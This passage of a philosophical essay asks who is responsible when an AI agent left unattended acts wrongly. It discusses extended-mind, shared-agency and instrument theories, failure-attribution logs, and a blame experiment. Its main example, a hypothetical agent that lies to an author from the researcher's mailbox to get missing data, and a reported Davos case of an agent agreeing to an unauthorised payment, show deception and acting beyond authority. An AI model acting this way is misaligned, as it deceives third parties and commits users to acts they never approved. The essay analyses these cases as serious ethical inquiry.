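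Heersmink also imagines a navy ship that sinks because a sailor didn't calibrate a sighting instrument. Depending on the chain of command, the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility. If the instrument had malfunctioned in a way nobody could control, he would hold none of them responsible. The weekend agent's message is closer to the first version, because the researcher had a chance to check what it was sending. But calibration is a known routine, and it's less obvious what check would have revealed beforehand that the AI agent might lie.

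### What logs can separate

Hanson's claim that contributions are inseparable can be partly tested, because AI agents often leave a log of their messages and tool use. Researchers now use such logs for "failure attribution", which means finding the step that caused an agent's task to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately led to the failure.

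One method, *DeFA* (2026), uses a language model to apply a counterfactual test. For each suspected step, the model assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible and whether taking it would have turned failure into success. If several steps meet both conditions, it compares how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence is. In one example, an AI agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gives a wrong count at step 19. DeFA selects step 16. Like Hanson, it identifies what the outcome depended on, but it also has a way to choose among several such steps.

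These methods still often pick the wrong step. In *DoVer* (2025), better prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% on one set of logs. A more structured method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) identified the right step in about 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% when a language model judged the whole log. These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the stronger models available in October 2026 might do better.

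Errors that AI agents make late in a run can be much easier to find than early ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports results for Magentic-One, a system in which several AI agents work together. Investigating models found only 8% of the decisive errors made early in a run, but 52% of those made late. Late errors often leave visible evidence, such as a failed command or information that conflicts with a source. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that AI agents can fail silently, so a wrong decision at step 7 may cause no visible trouble until much later.

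People also trace long runs inconsistently, and doing it by hand is prohibitively expensive, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Deciding which step was decisive can also require expert knowledge, so some of the answers used to score these methods may be doubtful. Hanson was right that separating contributions can be very hard, but the results depend on the kind of error and the method, which suggests that it isn't impossible in principle.

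The false message is a fairly easy case. It is in the researcher's sent mail, and anyone can compare it with the journal's policy. The log would show that the AI agent wrote the sentence and that the researcher's instruction didn't mention writing to anyone. Investigators can describe what each did without treating the researcher and the agent as an undivided whole.

The existing methods would still probably miss the lie, because they look for the cause of a failed task, and the lie brought in the missing data and may have helped the AI agent succeed. An investigator would first have to count deceiving someone as a failure. The counterfactual test would then identify the message, since the AI agent could have written honestly or reported that the data was missing. But the test would also identify the researcher's decision on Friday to let messages go out unread, since she could have required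 approval and might well have stopped the message if she had read it. Failure attribution compares steps taken by AI agents, so it gives no guidance on how to weigh her decision against the AI agent's.

A log also doesn't fully show why the AI agent chose to lie. The wording of the instruction and the way a company trained the model may both have contributed, and their effects may be as hard to separate as Hanson supposed. That mainly makes it hard to divide responsibility between the researcher and the company. We can still say that they share it without including the software.

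### Applying the theory to the false message

Extended agency theory does explain why the message worked. The false sentence came from the AI agent, and the researcher's name and mailbox made it credible, so a description of only one of their actions would be incomplete.

Hanson's account of punishment also leads to a sensible response, which is to take away the AI agent's access to the mailbox. He thinks that when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, or a parent takes a toy from a child who is misusing it, the penalty breaks up a harmful combination of person and thing. Heersmink finds this idea valuable but points out that only the human part of the combination experiences the penalty.

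The author, however, is owed an explanation and a correction, and may want the records back. An extended agency made up of a researcher, a mailbox and an AI agent can't provide these unless some person acts for it. Hanson says he is discussing general concepts, not the exact allocation of responsibility for particular events. So even if the researcher accepts that the whole agency was responsible, she still has to work out what she herself should tell the author.

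## Can an agent working unattended still extend its user's mind?

An AI agent probably doesn't extend its user's mind while it works unattended. On extended-mind accounts, a device is part of a person's thinking only if the two keep affecting each other, and that stops when the user leaves the agent to work alone. This test is stricter than Hanson's, which requires only that something was indispensable to the action. An unattended agent might still extend what its user does, or feel to her like part of herself.

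### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of a person's thinking takes place outside her head. Brie Gertler divides their argument into two parts, one about processes such as calculation and another, which she finds more contentious, about beliefs.

The argument about processes uses Tetris, a game in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn a block to see whether it will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers think that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen. They call the player and the game a coupled system, because each affects the other and both help determine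 what happens next.

To make their case about beliefs, Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, finds that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. On their view, if he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a false belief.

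Otto's notebook works like a memory because he uses it constantly, can easily access it, trusts its entries automatically, and endorsed them at some point in the past.

These conditions suit a device that someone consults from moment to moment. An entry in the notebook affects the world only when Otto reads and acts on it, so he has a chance to notice if something looks wrong. An AI agent with an e-mail account can act on what it has stored without anyone reading it first.

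### The four conditions over the weekend

The researcher may well have used the AI agent every day before Friday, which would count as constant use. Over the weekend she asked it for nothing and learned nothing from it. Clark and Chalmers allow for gaps in use, noting that the brain also loses some capacities during sleep. They think a resource is coupled closely enough if it is generally there when someone needs it. But unlike Otto's notebook, which does nothing while he sleeps, the AI agent took all 4,000 steps while the researcher was away.

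She could have opened her sent mail or the log at any time, but reading the log would have taken about 11 hours at ten seconds a step. Otto also knows to open his notebook when he wants an address, whereas the researcher had no particular reason to look for a message that she didn't know existed.

She clearly trusted the AI agent, but she trusted it to act well without knowing what it would do. That is more like trusting a colleague than trusting a notebook, because Otto trusts particular entries in his notebook and accepts them as he reads them.

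The AI agent fails the past-endorsement condition. Otto wrote down the address himself, but the researcher never accepted the claim that the journal required the data. At most she endorsed the overall task, and endorsing a task doesn't require endorsing every sentence it might lead to.

Treating the false sentence as part of her extended memory would be odd anyway, because it would mean she believed that the journal required the data, and the message would have been an honest mistake instead of a deception. If someone had asked her on Sunday about the journal's policy, she would probably have checked the journal's website, not the AI agent's log.

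Coupling also has to work in both directions at the time of the action. Clark and Chalmers contrast things that are "in the loop" with things at the far end of a long causal chain. Over the weekend, the researcher was at the far end of the chain, because her instruction on Friday affected the AI agent but nothing she thought on Saturday did. Sumner came closer to forming a coupled system with Claude, because he read some of its output, changed its instructions and looked at the new output.

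Heersmink treats close integration as a matter of degree. An AI agent that knew the researcher's field and writing style could score highly on personalisation even if it scored badly on information flow. But Heersmink thinks a device is part of someone's thinking only while she is using it. The agent could therefore become part of the researcher's thinking on Monday, when she goes through its results, even if it was not part of her thinking earlier, when it wrote to the author.

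In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources", and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises ahead. His description of hybrid thinking fits someone who works through a problem in conversation with a language model. It is harder to apply to the weekend agent, because nothing the agent found could enter the researcher's thinking until she looked at it.

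*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes "midtended" cognition as a new category for creative work with generative AI. It lies between creation that a person intends and directs from within, and processes that extend beyond her. An example might be a writer who accepts a model's suggested ending to her sentence and then builds on it. The false sentence fits this description less well, because the researcher hadn't seen it when it reached the author.

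### Devices that strengthen or weaken moral agency

Telakivi and colleagues ask how extending a person's thinking affects their moral responsibility. They discuss AI extenders, AI devices that do a substantial part of their users' thinking. One example is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on. She has become very good at navigating with it and doesn't question it when everything seems to be going well, but she would have hardly any navigation skills without it.

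An extender is part of a hybrid that is autonomous as a whole, but it is not autonomous by itself. Telakivi and colleagues contrast extenders with autonomous systems such as delivery robots. They write A[E] for a person A together with her extender E, and A+E for a collective of two agents. Because the extender isn't autonomous, A[E] doesn't involve collaboration or shared agency.

The weekend agent is more like the delivery robot than the navigation app, so the researcher and the agent did not make up an extended agent of the form A[E]. If "autonomous" here means operational autonomy, the same software could still be an extender at other times, such as on Thursday, when the researcher might have worked through an analysis with it line by line.

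Telakivi and colleagues count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, can weigh moral reasons for what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. A device can help her meet these conditions. For example, they imagine Riku, who wants to respond to other people's feelings but can't recognise them. A helmet that detects emotions lets him notice when he has upset someone, so he becomes responsible for how he behaves in situations he previously couldn't understand. They also imagine a device that helps a woman control her impulses and another that helps a woman with depression act on her decisions.

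A device can also undermine moral agency. Reko uses an AI assistant to plan his days and suggest replies to messages, until his choices come from the device instead of him. Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of things that never happened, so he bases his moral reasoning on false beliefs. Sari hands hard moral decisions to a device and loses her own motivation to do the right thing. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to demand of these people what they can no longer do. But they add that it matters whether someone chose to use the device and knew the risks.

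They also notice that it seems natural to call Riku and his helmet together a moral agent, but to call Reko a moral agent whom the technology is holding back. They suggest that we describe the cases differently because we can start from the moral agent and count as part of it whatever provides the capacities that make it one. This includes Riku's helmet but not Reko's assistant.

This makes the boundary of the agent depend on how well the device works. If Riku's helmet began to misread faces, it would stop being part of him just when it started to cause harm. That is awkward for anyone trying to work out who acted when something went wrong.

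The researcher's situation differs from Reko's. The AI agent didn't take over her choices during the weekend. On Friday she could choose freely, consider what might go wrong and act on her conclusions. This account doesn't make her any less responsible for leaving the agent alone with her mailbox. That might change if years of delegating left her unable to judge what she could safely delegate. Telakivi and colleagues worry about this kind of decline, as when the taxi driver's sense of direction fades.

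In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) moves further away from the individual, drawing on feminist criticism of individualist ideas of the self and treating individual responsibility as a special case of communal responsibility. An inquiry into the false message might then look at what the researcher's group taught her about delegation, without having to decide whether the AI agent was part of her mind.

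### People and machines as collective agents

A person and an AI system might form an agent together even if the system isn't part of the person's mind. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that they can do this without shared consciousness if they meet three criteria:

- **Goal alignment:** they share goals that guide what they do together, and the AI acts consistently with human values and social norms.
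- **Functional complementarity:** each has abilities that the other lacks, so together they can do more than either could alone.
- **Stable interactivity:** they stay reliably coupled and keep adjusting their goals to each other as circumstances change.

One of the paper's examples is a radiologist who uses an AI system to look for tumours. She learns to interpret the system's confidence levels and typical errors, while her feedback improves how it processes images.

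A long unattended run can preserve functional complementarity. The researcher knew which analysis was worth reproducing, and the AI agent could carry out thousands of steps in a weekend. Goal alignment was only partial, because both were working towards the reproduction but the agent's lie broke ordinary norms of honesty. Another agent might stay aligned for all 63 hours, but nobody would be there to notice if it didn't.

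The run lacked stable interactivity because the researcher gave no feedback and the AI agent asked for none. In the paper's account, people also keep continuous control over the system's goals, but the researcher had no such control over the aim of getting the data out of the author.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* gives the example of a flood rescue in which human operators are working with autonomous drones when the AI departs from its preset protocol to evacuate people first. The paper treats this as a sign of genuine agency in the whole system, which combines the AI's rapid assessment with human moral judgement. The weekend agent also adapted to an unexpected problem, but no human judgement went into its decision to deceive the author.

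Critics of such theories warn of cognitive bloat. If everything that contributes to someone's thinking is part of the thinker, minds become absurdly large. In the paper's example, a scholar uses Google and Wikipedia while writing an article, so her mind would temporarily include servers she has never seen.

The paper replies by distinguishing constitutive contributions from instrumental ones, which merely help. A component's contribution is constitutive only if the component is inseparable from how the whole system processes information and the system can't do without it. This is stricter than Hanson's criterion, under which being indispensable is enough. It also seems stricter than the view of Clark and Chalmers, who think a calculator can be part of someone's thinking if it is always available when needed. The paper uses calculators as an example of instrumental support.

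If the researcher could have given the same instruction to another company's AI agent, it is hard to see why the one she used should count as inseparable from her. The paper acknowledges that measuring how closely software is integrated with its user is still a big challenge.

The philosopher Robert Rupert objected that notebooks and human memory work too differently to belong to one kind. For example, old memories can interfere with new ones, but old notebook entries don't interfere with new entries. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that an AI system isn't passive like a notebook, because human feedback keeps reshaping it while its output keeps influencing human decisions. That may be true of the radiologist's system, but the reply works only as long as the feedback continues, so it doesn't support treating the researcher and the weekend agent as a collective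 agent.

### Extending a purpose

Someone could accept all this and still say that the AI agent extended what the researcher did, even though it didn't extend her thinking. People often act through processes they aren't attending to. A gardener who sets a sprinkler timer waters the lawn while he is asleep.

Noller's (2024) account of AI in *Extended human agency* could support this defence. He applies Clark and Chalmers's idea to action. In his account, purposes connect the person with the machine, and AI extends human agency by carrying out purposes that people have set. He thinks AI systems never set purposes for themselves, so autonomous human beings must always initiate their work.

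This account suits unattended work because a person can keep a purpose without attending to it. The researcher presumably still wanted the reproduction on Saturday, even if she was thinking about something else. Noller also distinguishes the account from Hanson's theory, and holds that we are ultimately responsible for the purposes we set.

The researcher's purpose, however, didn't include the lie. Suppose the gardener's sprinkler could find another source of water when his tap ran dry, and one night it used his neighbour's. Watering the lawn would still be his purpose, but it would be strange to say that he stole the water in his sleep. We might blame him for buying such a sprinkler and leaving it on overnight, but that is different from blaming him for theft.

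Noller could answer that the lie had a human origin too. AI systems learn from large collections of human language, which he thinks carry people's purposes and intentions. A language model has presumably learned from many texts in which people invent official requirements to get what they want. But those people were strangers, and even if the lie extended their purposes, that doesn't make it the researcher's action in particular.

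He also wants AI to be transparent to the purposes people set for themselves. He thinks problems arise when AI isn't properly integrated into everyday life, for example when it runs unnoticed in the background. By that standard, the weekend agent extended the researcher's agency when it ran the analysis but not when it deceived the author. The account is therefore more useful for telling good uses of AI from bad ones than for deciding who acted when an agent adopts an aim nobody gave it.

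### Feeling that an AI agent's acts are one's own

Users may also experience an AI agent's acts as their own. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, calls this state proxy agency. It gives the hypothetical example of an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades feel like hers because they are the ones she would usually have made. When the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders, she sees good results on her dashboard and doesn't intervene, because the new trades still seem like her own competent strategy.

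Proxy agency requires an AI agent that is personalised enough to carry out its user's intentions reliably. The user must also accept its actions without much scrutiny and experience them as things she would have done. The agent must act in the world, for example by trading or posting messages, and not only help her think.

The draft relies on research into the sense of agency, the feeling of starting one's own actions and influencing the world through them. It cites an experiment by Chambon and Haggard (2012), in which people felt more in control when a cue matched the action they then chose, even though their physical performance was the same. The draft infers that an AI agent whose choices match its user's intentions could have a similar effect. Automation can also reduce people's sense of agency, and the draft cites evidence that YouTube's autoplay and recommendations do this.

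That experiment suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to what people actually contributed, since a cue can change the feeling without changing how they perform. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* accepts that people's sense of authorship may not match their actual control. It presents the extended self as a claim about experience and function, and denies that the AI becomes part of the person legally or metaphysically.

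Suppose two researchers ran identical agents over a weekend, and the agents sent identical messages. On Monday, one researcher thinks the message is just what she would have written, while the other is appalled. It would be strange to conclude that only the first deceived the author. Their reactions can't change who wrote the messages two days earlier, though they may reveal something about the researchers' characters.

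The researcher also couldn't feel that the message was hers while she didn't know about it. The idea fits the investor better, because she can see her agent's trades and approves its strategies. But a similar feeling could have influenced the researcher on Friday. If months of good work had made the AI agent seem like part of her, she might not have thought to require approval for outgoing messages. This could help explain her decision but wouldn't excuse it, because she knew she was giving the agent her mailbox and wouldn't be watching.

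## Is a person who sets the goal acting with the AI agent, or using it?

A person who sets a goal and then leaves is probably using the AI agent. To act with it, she would have to do more, such as keep adjusting her plans to the agent's while it adjusted its plans to hers. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argued that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but act together with the people who start and supervise them. His account doesn't require a machine to be part of anyone's mind, so it might cover systems that extended-mind accounts leave out.

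### From basic to responsible agency

Nyholm starts from two crashes in 2016. In February, a Google self-driving car ran into a bus in California, and Google admitted it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

Nyholm was also answering philosophers such as Robert Sparrow, who thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow argued that its programmers can't fully predict what it does, the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. Nyholm thinks this argument works only if the weapon acts independently of people. Unpredictability isn't enough, because someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising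 algorithm can be responsible for harm they couldn't have predicted.

To find out how independent such machines are, he distinguishes four forms of agency, each more demanding than the one before:

1. **Basic agency** is pursuing goals on the basis of representations. An example is a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. **Principled agency** is pursuing goals within rules, as players do in a sport.
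3. **Supervised agency** is doing this while an authority, such as a referee, watches and can stop the agent or take over.
4. **Responsible agency** requires the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend it or change it in response.

Within the domain of traffic, a self-driving car can head for a destination, follow rules and defer to the driver or to the engineers who monitor and update it, but it can't discuss whether it drove well. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can obey its parents' rules but can't yet argue about them.

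### Playing, gardening and robbing a bank

Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a child whose parent tells it to rake the leaves and watches to make sure it does the job properly. He says the parent and child are acting together, even if the child does most of the work, because the child is serving the parent's goal under the parent's supervision. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch, by contrast, is acting on its own. In the car's case, the passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules.

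Partners in an action can differ greatly in how responsible they are for it. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises, ready to give orders if necessary. It seems clear that the adult is responsible and the child may not be.

He reasons the same way about two cases that Köhler later named Driver and Company. In Driver, a person in a self-driving car supervises it and would take over or change its instructions if necessary, so she is the responsible partner. In Company, the car's makers monitor it and regularly update it to fit their own judgements about how it should drive, so the engineers are mainly responsible.

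Many real journeys combine the two, since the traveller sets the goal and the company decides how to reach it. Nyholm lists questions that would help determine where responsibility lies in such cases, but doesn't try to settle how the traveller and the company should share it. With small changes, the questions also apply to the weekend agent.

| Question | Answer for the weekend agent |
|---|---|
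| Under whose supervision and control is it operating? | Nobody is watching, though the researcher has the power to intervene |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The researcher, and perhaps the company that runs it |
| Whose preferences about how to work does it follow? | Largely the company's, since the researcher gave only one instruction |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The researcher, who can read the log and her sent mail |
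| Who understands broadly how it functions? | The company, more than the researcher |

He adds that people can also be responsible because of what they own or the role they hold. The researcher heads the group, and the message carried her name.

Nyholm limits his account to systems that people can update and can control, or at least turn off. He accepts that people might one day lose control of advanced robots. Those robots would not be collaborating with anyone, and real responsibility gaps could appear. He thinks such cases need a separate framework.

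The weekend agent seems to fall within this limit, because the researcher could have shut it down and the company can presumably update it. It is less clear whether anyone supervised it. In Driver, supervising means paying attention to the road. In one of Nyholm's military cases, commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it doesn't serve those goals. Nyholm sees a clear parallel between this case and Driver. By that standard, the researcher supervised her AI agent all weekend if she would have stopped using it after a bad result on Monday.

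That is very weak supervision, since almost anyone who can stop using a product would count as supervising it. It also weakens the comparison with gardening. We can say that the parent and child are gardening together partly because the parent is there, watching how the child rakes. If the parent gave the order on Friday and went away until Monday, the child would still be raking for the parent, but it would be odd to say that the parent spent the weekend gardening.

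### What acting together requires

Köhler accepts that present AI systems have supervised agency, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the Driver, Company and bank robbery cases. But he denies that the people and the cars act together.

He compares two people who go for a walk together with two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Only the first pair is acting together, and on every major account this is because they share an intention. Margaret Gilbert thinks that sharing an intention involves a commitment to each other, which entitles each partner to the other's contribution. Only moral agents can have such obligations, so a car could not take part. John Searle thinks that each partner has an intention of the form "we intend", which can't be reduced to individual intentions. He thinks such intentions are a feature of biological organisms, which would also exclude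 the car.

Michael Bratman's account gives Nyholm a better chance, because it builds shared intention out of ordinary individual ones. As Köhler states it, Anna and Ben intend to do something together if and only if:

1. Anna intends that they do it, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh, meaning that they can carry out all the subplans together.
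3. All this is common knowledge between them.

A passenger and a self-driving car need not meet even the first condition. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car "intends" only to drive to a certain address. The car would still do everything the passenger wants. The other two conditions build on the first, so they wouldn't meet those either.

One could object that Bratman's account is about equals, whereas a passenger gives a car orders. Köhler answers with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of the account to hierarchies. On this extension, Anna and Ben act together in a hierarchy if they engage in a shared activity and one has authority over the other in it. If Anna has the authority, she must intend Ben to adopt her orders as subplans and to adjust his other subplans to fit. Ben must intend to do this, and both must know about these intentions.

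Under the extension, the subordinate in a hierarchy adjusts its subplans to fit the authority's, whereas equals adjust to each other. Both participants must still intend that they act together, so the passenger and car fail for the same reason as before. Shapiro's own account requires only that the participants accept a shared plan, but Köhler thinks the passenger and car need not do that either.

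His argument is weaker than the phrase "if and only if" suggests. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman says that he is offering sufficient conditions and doesn't need to settle whether they are also necessary. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. A passenger and a car might therefore act together without meeting the three conditions.

Nyholm would still have to explain what makes the activity of the person and the AI agent a shared one, and his own criteria don't seem to be enough. A driving examiner tells a candidate where to go, watches how she drives and can stop the car with a second brake pedal. The candidate is pursuing a goal the examiner set, under his supervision, but he isn't driving with her and can't claim a share of the credit if she passes.

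### An AI agent that plans with its user

A self-driving car needs only an address, but some AI agents write out a plan, ask the user to approve it and revise it as they go. Suppose the researcher had spent an hour on Friday planning the reproduction with her AI agent. The agent proposed a list of steps, she deleted one and kept the choice of statistical tests for herself, and the agent rearranged the rest to fit her changes. Sumner similarly spent three hours in discussion with Claude before translating Bun.

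Bratman's lecture gives five building blocks of a shared intention, using the example of two people travelling to Boston together:

- Each intends that they travel together.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their subplans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
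- All of this is largely out in the open.

The planning session does well on some of these points. The researcher and the AI agent both have access to a written plan that assigns work to each of them, and each has changed the plan in response to the other.

It does less well on the fourth. If the researcher abandoned the project and told the AI agent, it would presumably stop. But if the AI agent broke down, she would start another. Her intention doesn't depend on this particular agent's the way it would depend on a colleague's if she had promised to do the work with him, or if the project were no fun without him.

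The hardest question is whether the AI agent intends that it and the researcher reproduce the analysis together. Köhler assumes a functionalist theory of mind, which says that a system has an intention if one of its internal states plays the right causal role. He leaves open whether an AI system could be built to have intentions about what "we" do, but thinks most uses of AI don't require them. An AI agent that reserved some decisions for the researcher, and waited for her when it reached one, would show some sign of such an intention. But it might instead be treating her answers as input to a task of its own.

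Recent writers disagree about this. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's work to legal liability and finds only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. AI agents respond to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a task over many exchanges, so users come to trust them as partners and check them less. Yao says that present systems can't form we-intentions or take part in common knowledge, but supports this only by citing work from 2004. Language models can do many things that no system could then, so the claim needs a newer argument.

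*From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025), a paper on AI in collaborative learning, gives a more general reason. It argues that an AI system manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean, so it can't share anyone's goals or beliefs as a true collaborator would. If that were right, no amount of planning would make it a true collaborator. But functionalists hold that understanding requires only the right functions, and *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* takes their side.

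Strasser (2024) defends a middle position, on which interactions with language models are neither mere tool use nor fully social. She thinks philosophers don't yet have good concepts for them. People use real social skills in these exchanges, and doing so isn't pointless. That seems a fair description of the imagined hour of planning, in which the researcher would explain, object and negotiate much as she would with a human assistant.

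Even if the researcher and the AI agent planned the reproduction together, it wouldn't follow that they deceived the author together. As Bratman points out, plans are normally partial, and we fill in the details later. When we plan with someone else, those details have to mesh with their plans. If two people paint a house together and one of them steals the paint, they have painted the house together, but they haven't stolen the paint together unless the other knowingly took part in the theft. The researcher presumably planned to treat her colleagues honestly, and the lie didn't fit that plan.

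A written plan can also stop being shared without anyone noticing. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) treats plans as a form of joint commitment, but notes that recording a goal doesn't ensure that everyone reads it the same way or that it stays up to date. Even a plan that took an hour to make would have gone out of date when the AI agent found the dataset missing. The agent could have told the researcher and waited so that they could revise the plan together, but it would instead have revised the plan alone and used her name without consulting her.

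### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler thinks a more familiar relation, using something as an instrument, explains responsibility in Driver and Company. Most instruments aren't agents, but animals are, and people use horses to carry riders, dogs to find drugs and guard property, and cats to keep down mice. We already have norms for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

People who breed, train or sell animals must make sure that each animal is trained well enough for its intended job and that its users can reasonably control it. If the animal is dangerous, they must also reduce the risk, warn buyers and make sure users know how to handle it. People who use animals have duties too. For example, a police officer with an attack dog must know the risks, check that the dog has had suitable training and keep it from harming bystanders.

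Köhler applies these norms to AI. Designers must train a system properly for its job, build in safety measures, leave users a reasonable amount of control and test whether they have succeeded. Users must protect bystanders and avoid modifications that make the system more dangerous. He thinks the norms for AI should be stricter, because designers and users have more control over an AI system than over an animal and can assess its risks better.

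This last claim is only partly true of the weekend agent. The researcher could set the agent's permissions far more exactly than anyone can limit what a dog does. But she could hardly have predicted which sentence the agent would write after several hundred steps, and a trainer may well be better at predicting her dog. If so, the researcher had reason to be strict about the permissions.

Köhler doesn't think it matters whether the instrument is an agent. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine that works partly by chance, when each has a five percent chance of harming an innocent bystander. He thinks the morally relevant factors are how much control people have, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

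He can also use this to answer people who think unpredictable AI leaves nobody responsible. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, but this is harmless. Sending an armed robot into battle without being able to predict what it will do is reckless, so its designers or users would be responsible for the result. Even a reliable attack dog may do harm that nobody could have ruled out, and people who use one knowing that risk are often responsible for the harm.

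Köhler also redescribes the bank robbery as a case in which the adult uses the child as an instrument. That may be true, but the adult could still be robbing the bank with the child, just as a builder can use an apprentice's labour while building a wall with him. Köhler's redescription explains who is responsible, but he needs his separate argument about shared intention to rule out collaboration.

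Köhler points out that he and Nyholm would ask many of the same questions after an accident. Their views differ more when supervision lapses. For Nyholm, people are responsible because they start, supervise and manage a collaboration, so without supervision he loses part of the basis for holding them responsible.

### Instruments nobody is watching

Köhler assumes supervised agency too, so his conclusion doesn't automatically cover an AI agent that works alone. But some of his examples involve very little supervision. A cat catches mice while its owners are asleep, and a guard dog is useful partly because its owner doesn't have to be there. If the dog bites a postman at night, we don't excuse the owner because she was asleep. We ask whether it was reasonable to leave that dog in that yard and whether she had put up a fence. Köhler's comparison between the dog and the chance-driven machine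 doesn't depend on supervision either.

The instrumental view still applies when people stop watching, because they can be held responsible for deciding to leave the instrument alone. They can also be held responsible for starting something they can't stop. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose when she knows she can't call it back is usually more to blame for what it does. The view is harder to apply when a careful user loses control through no fault of her own, for example because an outsider has altered the software. We would then have to consider whether the outsider or whoever should have secured the system is responsible, or accept that it was an accident.

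An instrument can also choose a method its user would reject, as when a dog sent to fetch a ball runs through the neighbour's flower bed. AI agents choose their own methods on a larger scale, which is partly why people use them. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way. So the researcher couldn't have approved every subgoal in advance without giving up much of the benefit of using the agent.

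But an AI agent, unlike a dog, can agree to a contract in its user's name. Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

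Yao distinguishes using an unauthorised means from substituting a new goal. To tell which has happened, a court would look through the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the agent's subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary means–end way?
- Did the step fall within the agent's permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, for example because it was irreversible or affected someone else, and did the agent take it without asking?

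The sponsorship was an unauthorised means of getting Heyneman into Davos. The false message was also an unauthorised means, since the researcher's goal required the missing data and the AI agent wrote to the author to get it. She had allowed the agent to use her mailbox, but the message affected another person and the agent sent it without asking. If the agent had used her mailbox for something unrelated to her goal, it would have substituted a goal of its own.

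When a user sets only the goal and the AI agent uses means she did not authorise, Yao compares her to someone who hires an independent contractor. Under common law, a client who specifies the result but leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for those methods. Yao would therefore place liability mainly on the developer or deployer who let the agent take such steps without limits or confirmation. The user might share liability if she had knowingly given the agent blanket authority.

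This proposal concerns compensation under tort law, but its moral implications seem to conflict with Köhler's. On the contractor model, a user answers less for the methods the less she controls them, whereas on the animal model, giving a risky agent more freedom can make her more negligent. The animal model fits the weekend agent better. Leaving the methods to a builder is fair partly because he can be asked to justify them and to pay for damage. If an AI agent can't do that, its user has more reason to limit it beforehand. The developer can also be at fault, since it could have built the agent to ask before messaging a stranger.

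### How people share out blame

Both philosophers rely on what seems right about their cases. Nyholm finds it "quite clear" that the adult is responsible for the bank robbery, and Köhler accepts this and looks for a better explanation. Neither tested whether other people agree. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in four experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. They tested whether people hold a human worker more responsible for a team's mistake if the other member is an AI system.

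Participants recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Some participants read about a team of two people, and others read about a person working with an AI system. Participants either imagined themselves as the person or judged someone else. They then divided responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100, with higher scores assigning more of it to the person.

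The table gives the average scores. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | Who was judged | Mistake | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
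| 2 | 602 in both versions | Someone else | Falsified financial information | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
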